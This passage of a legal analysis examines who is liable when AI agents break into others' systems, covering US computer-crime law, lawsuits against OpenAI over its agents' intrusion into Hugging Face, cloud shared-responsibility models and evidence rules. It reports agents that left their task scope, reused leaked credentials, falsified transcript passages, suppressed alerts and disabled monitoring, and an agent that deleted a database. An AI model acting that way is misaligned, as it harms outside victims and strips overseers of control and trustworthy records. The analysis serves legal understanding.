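| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss, even without recklessness |

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that claimants could use the recklessness provision. A claimant could argue that a company recklessly disregarded a known risk if it gave a capable model hacking tasks, turned off its safeguards and left it a route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

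The two earlier cases that Cohen and colleagues rely on do not solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and crashed computers. He meant the program to enter other people's computers but not to damage them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that Porsche had sent deliberately and that allegedly damaged a car's system. These cases help against a defendant that meant to reach the computers but not to harm them, whereas OpenAI can say that it never meant its agents to reach Hugging Face.

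The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), raises the possibility of wilful blindness, where a defendant that deliberately avoids confirming a fact can be treated as if it knew. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness is not enough. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert on June 27, but misjudging a warning is different from trying not to see it. A company that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning what its agents were doing would be in a much worse position.

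Alston & Bird also distinguish cases by what the user told the agent to do. If a user tells an agent to hack a rival, the user's intent is enough. If the instruction is vague, such as the Australian user's request for a place in a full fitness class, a court may ask whether unauthorised access was a sufficiently foreseeable result. Intent is hardest to prove when neither the developer nor the deployer could reasonably have anticipated what the agent did. Ignored warnings, disabled safeguards or excessive permissions would weaken the defence that they could not have anticipated it.

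Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document why they reduced a model's safeguards, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the same document could prove that the company knew about the risk. It is most useful to a company that followed the precautions in it.

The closest civil ruling so far concerns Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, which logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them. Amazon alleged that this continued after it had expressly revoked Perplexity's authorisation. According to Alston & Bird, a court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction. By late July, Perplexity's appeal was pending and the injunction was on hold.

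Alston & Bird note that the court applied ordinary computer-access law and focused on the revoked permission rather than on whether a person had directed each login. This reasoning is encouraging for a company that finds an unwanted agent on its systems and tells the agent's operator to stop, but it is less useful to a victim such as Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents were attacking it until the attack was over.

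A victim also cannot sue under the CFAA for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, software or firmware. This rule mostly protects a developer that supplied the model but did not run the agent. A victim who claims that the developer carelessly trained a model that was prone to hacking would need to use negligence or product liability law instead. The rule protects a deployer less, because claims against a deployer are usually about how it used the agent.

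California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, is more favourable to victims. It has no $5,000 threshold and allows three years to sue. It also applies to a defendant that knowingly "causes" someone else's computer to be accessed without permission, which better describes a company whose agent broke in. But the claimant still has to prove knowledge, and only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can claim compensation.

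Federal prosecutors may also bring cases. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, directs the Attorney General to prioritise computer-crime cases involving AI. The order gives victims no new right to sue, as Alston & Bird point out, but prosecutors could uncover evidence that a victim could not get alone.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", whether they are developers, deployers or companies like Cursor that build products on another company's model.

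The section explicitly preserves other defences. A defendant can present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could argue that it had no reasonable way to foresee the escape, or that Hugging Face's own security weaknesses contributed to the damage, but it could not defend itself by saying that the agents had decided to attack.

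The forbidden defence may be hard to separate from the permitted ones in practice, because a developer that says it could not have predicted its model's behaviour is still relying partly on the model's autonomy. The statute probably has its clearest effect on the argument that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation, as an unexpected crime by a stranger sometimes does. Without that argument, the dispute is about what the company should have anticipated and prevented.

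AB 316 does not create a new ground for a claim either. It stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but the claimant must still prove every element of negligence, or the knowledge that a computer-misuse statute requires. Barring that defence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

### The suits over Hugging Face

Two suits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court raise these questions, but Hugging Face filed neither of them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that LASST's suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

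LASST wants a court order that would stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It does not seek damages. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime statute, but cannot claim compensation under that statute because it does not own the computers that the agents entered. It is instead suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws. Private claimants under that law can get injunctions and restitution, but not damages.

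The case depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). For its claim about the agents, LASST cites a report by the research nonprofit METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), METR found reasoning in which some agents recognised that their conduct was unethical and outside the task's scope.

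That evidence is striking, but it may not be enough to prove that OpenAI had the required knowledge. The law often attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, and LASST needs the court either to do the same for software or to find that OpenAI's staff knew what the agents were doing. To show that staff knew, LASST relies on choices such as turning off safeguards and giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Those choices are good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents were entering Hugging Face. LASST's separate claim, that OpenAI's practices were unfair because they push the cost of its risky decisions onto others, may not require the same proof of knowledge.

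LASST must also show standing, meaning it was harmed enough to be allowed to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident.

This argument is plausible in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to rely on staff time that it had diverted to oppose an insurer's policy, which the association estimated at 200 to 250 hours. An organisation can rely on such time only if it was responding to a threat to its mission and did not spend the time on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work, so the break-in did not divert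 it from anything. LASST would answer that it had to put aside other projects it had planned.

Even if LASST wins, the order it wants might be hard to enforce. After another escape, OpenAI could say that it had not "knowingly" accessed anything, and the parties would argue again about what it knew. An order to isolate dangerous tests or monitor them continuously would be easier to check.

OpenAI has called the LASST suit "completely without merit", though it has described the Hugging Face break-in as serious and says it has taken a series of actions in response. Hugging Face had not sued when LASST filed. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead for that reason and suggested "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Hugging Face may simply have decided that suing was not worth the trouble. OpenAI is one of its customers and helped with its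 investigation, and Hugging Face's known losses may be small compared with the cost of a long lawsuit.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, brought the other suit on November 16. Bonta does not face LASST's standing problem, because state law lets the Attorney General enforce the Unfair Competition Law for the public. He also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights a community shares.

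A major part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled people about safety. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. A claim based on misleading statements avoids some of the hardest questions about agents, because the state needs to prove what OpenAI told people and that it was likely to mislead them, but not that anyone intended a break-in.

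OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state disputes the last claim and accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of the incidents.

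The reply about other labs has some merit as a complaint about selective enforcement, especially since Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies, but it is a weak legal defence. Although *The T.J. Hooper* was a negligence case, its reasoning would also be a problem for OpenAI here, because a risky practice does not become acceptable when a whole industry adopts it.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much larger if it counted each misleading statement separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson,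 based on a count of its individual misleading communications about pelvic mesh.

None of this would necessarily pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. Civil penalties go to public funds, and restitution returns money or property that a defendant took from someone through an unfair practice. It does not cover the wider losses the practice caused.

Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on liability or standing by early December. A judgment for the state could still help Hugging Face, because California courts sometimes let a new claimant rely on an issue the defendant has already fought and lost. Hugging Face would then have to prove only the remaining parts of its claim, including the amount of its loss. A settlement without an admission of fault would help it much less.

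## What hosting providers answer for

LASST and California's Attorney General sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had hosted the agents itself. Most deployers rent servers from a cloud company, and a victim that can't collect from the deployer will seek payment from that company.

The cloud company's first defence will usually be its shared-responsibility model.

### How cloud providers divide the tasks

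The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides security work between AWS and its customers. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers its buildings, hardware and network, and the software that splits one machine among several customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, and how much work that involves depends on which services it rents.

A customer that rents a bare server must install operating-system updates, secure its applications and configure the firewall. If it uses a managed storage service, AWS runs the operating system and platform, while the customer decides who may read the data and how to encrypt it. For finished software, such as an online office suite, Google Cloud does most of the security work, but the customer still controls access and chooses what to store.

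| Task | Rented server | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect buildings, hardware and network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the application | Customer | Both | Mostly provider |
| Decide who and what has access | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Classify and protect the data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

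Microsoft likewise holds the customer responsible for data, devices, accounts and access management in every case. Access matters most for agents, because an agent can only do damage with the access it has or manages to get. But a customer can only restrict access with the controls its provider offers. For example, every token Railway let PocketOS issue could delete data.

Google Cloud acknowledges weaknesses in the shared responsibility model. It says that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration, that customers struggle to keep up with changing products, and that responsibilities during an incident "aren't easily defined". Under its alternative, "shared fate", the provider supplies secure starting configurations and helps customers get insurance. That may prevent some losses, but it does not commit Google to paying for those that still occur.

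### The versions for AI and agents

Microsoft divides AI services into three layers. The platform layer is the model and the machines that run it, the application layer is the product built around the model, and the usage layer is how people use that product. Microsoft secures the infrastructure and provides safeguards at the platform layer. Customers must deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads.

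Microsoft's explanation of the layers does not mention agents, but the company has reused the layers in slides on agent security, which put plugins in the application layer and identity and access in the usage layer. An agent needs both to delete a database. If a customer buys a finished agent, the vendor supplies the plugin and the customer grants the access, so each can blame the other for a deletion.

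AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* divides responsibility for agents on the AgentCore service between AWS and the customer. AWS isolates each session in its own virtual machine and keeps the underlying system patched. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, its permissions, the commands it runs and protection against prompt injection. Any code inside the virtual machine can obtain the agent's AWS credentials, so the customer has to limit what those credentials permit.

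AWS also warns that the permissions its command-line tool generates are too broad for production use. A deployer that leaves them in place has neglected a task assigned to it. A claimant could reply that AWS made the unsafe setting easier to use than a safe one.

It is less clear who must stop a run. AWS lets customers give an agent full control of a rented server, which allows the agent to shut down the processes that collect its logs. *AWS's Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* makes the customer responsible for what the agent does there, but notes that AgentCore can still terminate the server. AWS can therefore stop the agent, but has no stated duty to do so when the agent attacks a third party. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which gives general advice on autonomous agents, recommends automated kill switches but does not say how AWS and the customer should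 divide the work of building and operating them.

Industry groups have tried to fill these gaps. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, a coalition of technology companies, starts from the principle that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The application developer must build a way for people to override the agent, and the organisation using it must set the rules and train its staff. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander has about ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation, slightly longer than the nine seconds the deletion at PocketOS took.

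CoSAI does not keep to its own principle. For the most autonomous agents, it makes the agent platform share accountability with the application developer. It also lists override mechanisms among the platform's tasks, although it tells application developers to build them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) makes an "Agent Owner" ultimately accountable for everything the agent does, and the owner cannot delegate that accountability. This would give a victim one obvious company to approach, but it would not help if that company had no money. If courts treated the model as a rule about liability, a careless hosting provider could also pay too little.

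### Why the division does not bind a stranger

These models divide tasks between companies that do business with each other. Even if a provider writes its version into a customer's contract, tort law and statute determine whether the provider owes an outside victim anything.

AWS's published division of responsibilities is still useful evidence. If an agent escaped its virtual machine and damaged another customer's data, AWS would have failed at a task it assigns to itself. If the agent used excessive permissions that the deployer had granted, the same document would help AWS.

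Courts have allowed people with no contract with a cloud company to sue it for negligence. Accellion sold file-transfer software to organisations, and attackers exploited flaws in it to steal personal data. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) reports that a judge let consumers' negligence claim proceed in October 2024 because they had plausibly alleged that Accellion owed them a duty of care. WBK's *Consumers’ Negligence Claims Survive in Data Breach Class Action Against Cloud Provider* describes a similar earlier ruling by a federal judge in South Carolina about Blackbaud, which stored data for schools, hospitals and charities and suffered a ransomware attack in 2020.

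Neither ruling found the provider negligent, and both concerned people whose data had passed through the provider's own product. A company that an agent attacks from a rented server has a weaker claim against the host, because the host never held the company's data or promised anyone it would be protected.

### Capital One on AWS

In 2019, former AWS employee Paige Thompson stole the data of about 100 million people who had applied for Capital One credit cards. *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (Burnson, 2022) reports that she built a tool to find misconfigured AWS accounts and broke into those of more than 30 customers.

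Capital One had misconfigured a firewall on one of its rented servers. Thompson used the firewall to send a request to AWS's metadata service, an internal address where a server gets its temporary credentials. The bank had given those credentials access to far more stored data than a firewall needed. Under AWS's model, the customer was responsible for both mistakes.

The claimants argued that AWS was also at fault. One complaint, described in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*, alleged that AWS had left known vulnerabilities unaddressed. Encryption had not protected the data, because AWS automatically decrypted it for anyone with the right credentials. In November 2019, AWS released a version of the metadata service that blocks many attacks of this kind. The release does not prove that AWS had been negligent, but it shows that AWS could make a customer's mistake less dangerous.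 Agents on AgentCore also get their credentials from a metadata service, so the problem is still relevant.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. OCC (2020) faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for correcting the problems too slowly. The regulator's findings also covered network security controls, according to Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020). The fine was for the bank's own management, and using a reputable cloud company did not excuse its failures.

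Consumers filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon. In September 2020, a federal judge in Virginia let negligence and other claims proceed in part against both companies (Mealey's, 2020). Capital One asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that Virginia negligence law had covered only physical injury, not economic loss. Amazon joined that request (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling*, 2020). The judge refused, and Virginia's Supreme Court later declined to consider the question.

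The claimants reviewed nearly 3 million pages of the defendants' documents and took 48 depositions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The parties then settled while Amazon's request for judgment in its favour was still pending, so the court never decided whether AWS had been negligent.

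Capital One agreed to pay $190 million, and in return the consumers released both Capital One and AWS from further claims (Moore & Van Allen's *Capital One Reaches $190 Million Settlement*). Both companies denied liability (American Banker's *Capital One settles class-action cyber lawsuit for $190 million*). The settlement's public terms would not show any private payment AWS made towards it. The court that sentenced Thompson also ordered her to pay $40.7 million in restitution, which the judge kept at her resentencing (CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*). An individual is unlikely to be able to pay that much.

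### The Snowflake customer accounts

Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies. In 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied the data and demanded money. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected, including Ticketmaster and AT&T. From AT&T, the criminals copied call and text records covering nearly all of its mobile customers.

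Mandiant found no evidence that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own corporate systems. Malware on other computers, some of them contractors', had captured the passwords, in some cases years earlier. The affected accounts did not require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), and customers had left old passwords in use.

The customers were responsible for the tasks that failed, but Snowflake had made one of those tasks harder. Users had to enrol themselves in multi-factor authentication, and Snowflake did not give administrators a simple way to require it for everyone in an account until July 2024, after the thefts. It later made multi-factor authentication the default for people using new accounts. A claimant could argue that one change by Snowflake would have cost much less than waiting for each customer to persuade its staff to enrol.

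Consumers sued Snowflake as well as its customers, and a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Montana, where Snowflake has its headquarters. Customers were the first to settle. AT&T agreed in 2025 to pay $28 million over the Snowflake theft, as part of a larger settlement that also covered a separate breach. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million.

No regulator appears to have fined Snowflake over the thefts. In September 2024, AT&T agreed to pay $13 million to end a US telecoms regulator's investigation of an earlier breach, in which attackers stole customer data from another supplier's cloud. That supplier should have deleted the data years before, but the regulator pursued AT&T, which had the legal duty to protect its customers' information.

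Both breaches suggest that a cloud customer is likely to pay first, even if the provider could have made the system safer. They are less informative about runaway agents because Capital One, AT&T and Ticketmaster had direct relationships with the people whose data they lost. A victim of an agent may have no relationship with either the deployer or its host, and so less reason to pursue only the deployer.

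### Immunity and notice

A host may have a defence that a deployer lacks. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects many kinds of online service besides social media, but only against claims that depend on publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let them sue Snapchat's maker because their claim was about the product's design, which section 230 did not cover.

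A host can keep this protection even after being told about a problem. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), another appeals court held that AOL was immune even though a man had repeatedly complained about false messages posted in his name.

EU law gives notice much more weight. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for information it stores for a user if it does not know the information or activity is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or disable access. Article 8 bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

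A host that loses the European exemption is liable only if the victim establishes a claim under national law. The exemption also does not apply if the user acts under the host's authority or control, so a cloud company could not use it for agents it runs itself.

### The cloud an agent runs on

A cloud company usually knows who pays for the server and how much traffic leaves it. It does not normally know what instructions the agent received, and customers would object if it read their data to find out. An agent attacking another company may look much like one doing authorised security testing.

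The host can shut the server down, so it matters when the host was warned. Suppose an agent corrupts a victim's records for three days, and after the first day the victim sends the host a precise complaint that includes the attacking address. If the host ignores the complaint, the victim has a plausible negligence claim for the later damage. The claim for the first day's damage is much weaker, unless the host had already received warnings about the same customer.

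Even the later damage may not be recoverable in the United States, where there is generally no duty to control another person's conduct. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their services. Providing the same service to everyone and failing to remove some users was not enough to make the companies liable. That case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, not negligence, but a cloud company would cite it against any claim that it had assisted an attack.

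Section 230 fits this kind of host poorly. If an agent wipes a victim's database, the victim is complaining about an attack, and stopping a running program is not obviously a publishing decision. The European exemption is more promising because the Digital Services Act's preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting. But the exemption covers liability for stored information, and courts would have to decide whether that includes the actions of a program that a customer stores and runs on the host's servers.

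Modal could have shut down the customer's application that relayed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would first have needed a reason to suspect the application. A rule based on notice would help most in an intrusion like that one, which lasted several days, but it would not help against a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.

### A service the agent passes through

Some hosts only store and distribute uploaded files and don't rent the deployer a server. PyPI, the Python package registry, hosted a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded, and PyPI removed it after about an hour. A claimant against PyPI would have to show that a reasonable registry would have caught the package sooner.

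Section 230's protection is strongest against a claim that PyPI should have rejected or removed another party's package, because this closely resembles a claim that a website should have removed a user's post. In Europe, removing the package promptly would help PyPI keep its exemption from liability. Neither rule would protect the company whose agent uploaded the package.

Shopping sites, email services and other platforms where users have accounts may see a valid login and be unable to tell whether a person or an agent is using it. If they can detect agents, they can try to block them, as Amazon did with Perplexity's agent. A claimant might then argue that a platform that could have blocked an agent was careless to let it in.

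*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare ways of allocating the power to decide which agents can use a platform. If the platform can refuse any agent, it can protect its systems, but it can also block useful agents to protect its own business, which discourages investment in them. If users have a right to bring any agent they like, the agent's provider has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu favour protecting access only for agents that meet verifiable standards for security, auditing and user authorisation.

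The proposal's numerical examples are illustrations, not estimates from real disputes. But the proposal does affect liability. If the law forces a platform to admit a certified agent, it would be unfair to blame the platform merely for doing so. The platform could still be at fault if it ignored signs that the agent no longer met the standard.

### A platform that offers an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The platform that distributes it might just store the files, as Hugging Face does for many models, or it might also run the model for customers.

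A platform that only stores a model's files cannot see what downloaders do with them, and deleting its copy leaves other copies in place. It may know that the model is dangerous in general, for example because the uploader advertises that it has no safeguards, without knowing about any particular attack. If the same files were available elsewhere, the victim would also struggle to prove that removing them would have prevented its loss.

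The platform could probably invoke section 230, because another party supplied the files. The European exemption could also apply until the platform learned that the files were illegal. Distributing a model that can help with hacking is not necessarily illegal, so a complaint about the model's capabilities may not oblige the platform to remove it.

A platform that runs the model has more control, since it can cut off a customer, limit usage and filter the model's output. CoSAI makes whoever serves a model responsible for checking its outputs. The platform's legal protection is also weaker, because its own computers generate the output. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, though the Court did not decide the point. It is also doubtful that the European exemption covers text or commands that no user gave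 the platform to store.

Axios poses the case of an agent built on an open model and run in a rented cloud. Under CoSAI's chart, the customer deploying the agent is responsible for the model as well as the application. The customer has to test the model and add safeguards, which the model's developer would do if it ran the model itself. The developer cannot switch the agent off. The cloud company can, but it sees little more than a customer using a powerful computer.

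In that case, the victim would naturally sue the deployer first. But if the deployer is a small business with few assets, the victim has a strong financial reason to argue that the cloud company should have noticed something wrong.

### Whether hosts should pay a share

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying models may also deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. That condition makes a host's responsibility narrower than it would be under a rule that made it pay whenever harmful activity happened on its machines.

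There are good reasons to include hosts. They can often identify a customer whom the victim cannot, and they can stop an agent when the deployer is asleep or unaware. They also choose the defaults, so Snowflake could add a simple control for all its customers, and Railway could delay every deletion made through the channel the agent used. It would be odd for the law to ignore an inexpensive precaution that only the host could take.

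The case against making hosts liable is strongest when they would have to monitor their customers. Constant inspection would expose confidential data and might still miss an attack. A host that feared paying for every harmful agent would also shut down legitimate ones, and a mistaken shutdown could take a hospital or payment service offline. Careful customers would share the cost through higher prices, and small hosts and free registries might be unable to afford the claims.

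These objections are much weaker when the host failed at a task it controlled or ignored a precise and credible warning. A court can ask why AWS left an agent running after a victim reported the attack, even if AWS has no duty to monitor every agent. The host's share would then depend on how much of the loss it could have prevented after the warning arrived.

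## Dividing damages among several parties at fault

Before a court can assign a share of the damages to a host or anyone else, the victim must prove which agent caused its loss and which company's carelessness led to the agent's act.

### Tracing the loss to a company

Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which recorded what the intruder did on its machines but not whose agents were responsible. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline of the incident, OpenAI found out whose they were when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. The companies identified the attacker only by comparing what each knew.

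If the attacker doesn't come forward, a victim in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to subpoena a hosting provider for its customer's name. But the address in the victim's logs may lead to the wrong company. The attack on Hugging Face came through a relay, so a subpoena to Modal would probably have produced the name of a customer who had only left an application open.

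Even when the victim has found the right company, it may be hard to isolate the failure that caused the loss. According to OpenAI, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. Agents in separate test runs could then use those credentials. Many of OpenAI's research workloads also shared a single Artifactory login. Because OpenAI ran all of these agents, a court would not need to separate their contributions to a loss. If the agents had belonged to five deployers, the victim would have to show which deployers contributed.

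METR (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour using more than 70,000 of their messages and about 1,300 transcripts. It still struggled to find all the relevant activity, and some transcripts contained small falsified passages. An ordinary victim would have much less evidence.

Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from an agent's log:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
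- Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act, without confirmation?

At PocketOS, the agent was pursuing a legitimate goal when it deleted the data to try to get past a login problem. The token allowed the deletion, but nobody had given it to the agent for that purpose, and nobody confirmed the irreversible act. Yao would treat this as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, and would tend to blame the companies that had failed to restrict the agent. If the harmful step had no connection to the user's goal, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

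These questions are more useful for separating the user's responsibility from that of the companies behind the agent than for dividing the blame among those companies. The log can show that nothing blocked the deletion, but not whether Cursor, Anthropic or Railway should have blocked it.

### Keeping the evidence

An outside victim rarely has the agent's log, so it depends on other companies to keep their logs. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials about the intrusion. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their letter, which covers "the use of any other accounts or services". Records about the relay and the exposed accounts could help divide the damages by showing how much others contributed.

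The states also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Employees can explain decisions that aren't recorded in any log, such as why on-call staff let the test continue on June 27.

The letter cannot force OpenAI to hand anything over. Alabama, which had signed it, served a subpoena later in August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The documents go to the states, so Hugging Face would still have to request its own copies if it sued.

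A preservation letter still helps, and a victim can send one itself. American companies generally have to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a letter makes it hard for them to deny that they expected a lawsuit. The victim should also write to the hosting provider and any service the agent passed through, since those companies may delete their logs on a schedule.

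A federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. Yao would also let courts draw that inference, or shift the burden of proof, when the party that controlled the logging has missing or selectively designed logs.

Yao's rule would be more useful for agents. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company found that its internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reported in November. An agent could erase its own records without any person intending to hide anything, and the federal presumption would then not apply. But the deployer could have stored the records where the agent could not reach them, so it seems fair that the deployer, rather than the victim, should bear the consequences of their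 loss.

### Inferring fault

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) argues that a claimant can prove fault through circumstantial evidence, without finding a faulty line of code. The title refers to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863). In that case, a barrel of flour fell from the defendant's premises onto a man in the street. He could not show what went wrong inside, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

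*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) takes the same view. Finding an agent inside a stranger's database is reasonably good evidence that its deployer failed to contain it. It is weaker evidence against the developer, since even a well-trained model could do damage if the deployer gave it too much access.

Traditionally, the doctrine also required the defendant to have exclusive control over whatever caused the accident. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court relaxed this requirement for a patient who woke from an operation with an injured shoulder. The patient had been unconscious and could not know who was responsible, so the court required all the doctors and nurses involved to explain their conduct. A victim could argue that the developer, deployer and host similarly hold all the evidence. But the medical staff had accepted responsibility for the patient's care, whereas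 these companies may have had no relationship with the victim. Courts have also been cautious about extending *Ybarra*.

Lior also suggests market-share liability when nobody can identify the company that made the AI. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not tell which manufacturer had supplied it. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Under the same rule, a developer whose models ran half of all agents would pay half the damages for an agent of unknown origin.

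This seems a poor fit for break-ins. The DES manufacturers all sold essentially the same harmful drug, but AI models differ in how readily they attack other systems, so a careful developer could pay for harm caused by a careless competitor. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine beyond DES. The doctrine would be easier to defend if developers had all trained their models on the same dangerous component and the records had disappeared years later.

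### Proof under the EU directive

People harmed by defective software in the European Union will soon have more help proving their claims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, which could help when the evidence is thousands of pages of agent logs.

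The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive creates several presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
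| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a family asks an agent to sort their photographs and it deletes them instead. The family could argue that this was an obvious malfunction, and the maker would then have to prove that the agent was not defective. The family would not have to explain how the model worked.

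A company whose systems an agent corrupts cannot use these rules, because the directive compensates only natural persons. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over AI, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022). The European Commission later withdrew it, so companies depend on national rules of evidence. An American company can usually demand extensive documents from the defendant after filing suit, so it may find it easier to prove fault than a European company with the same loss.

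### Separating the harms

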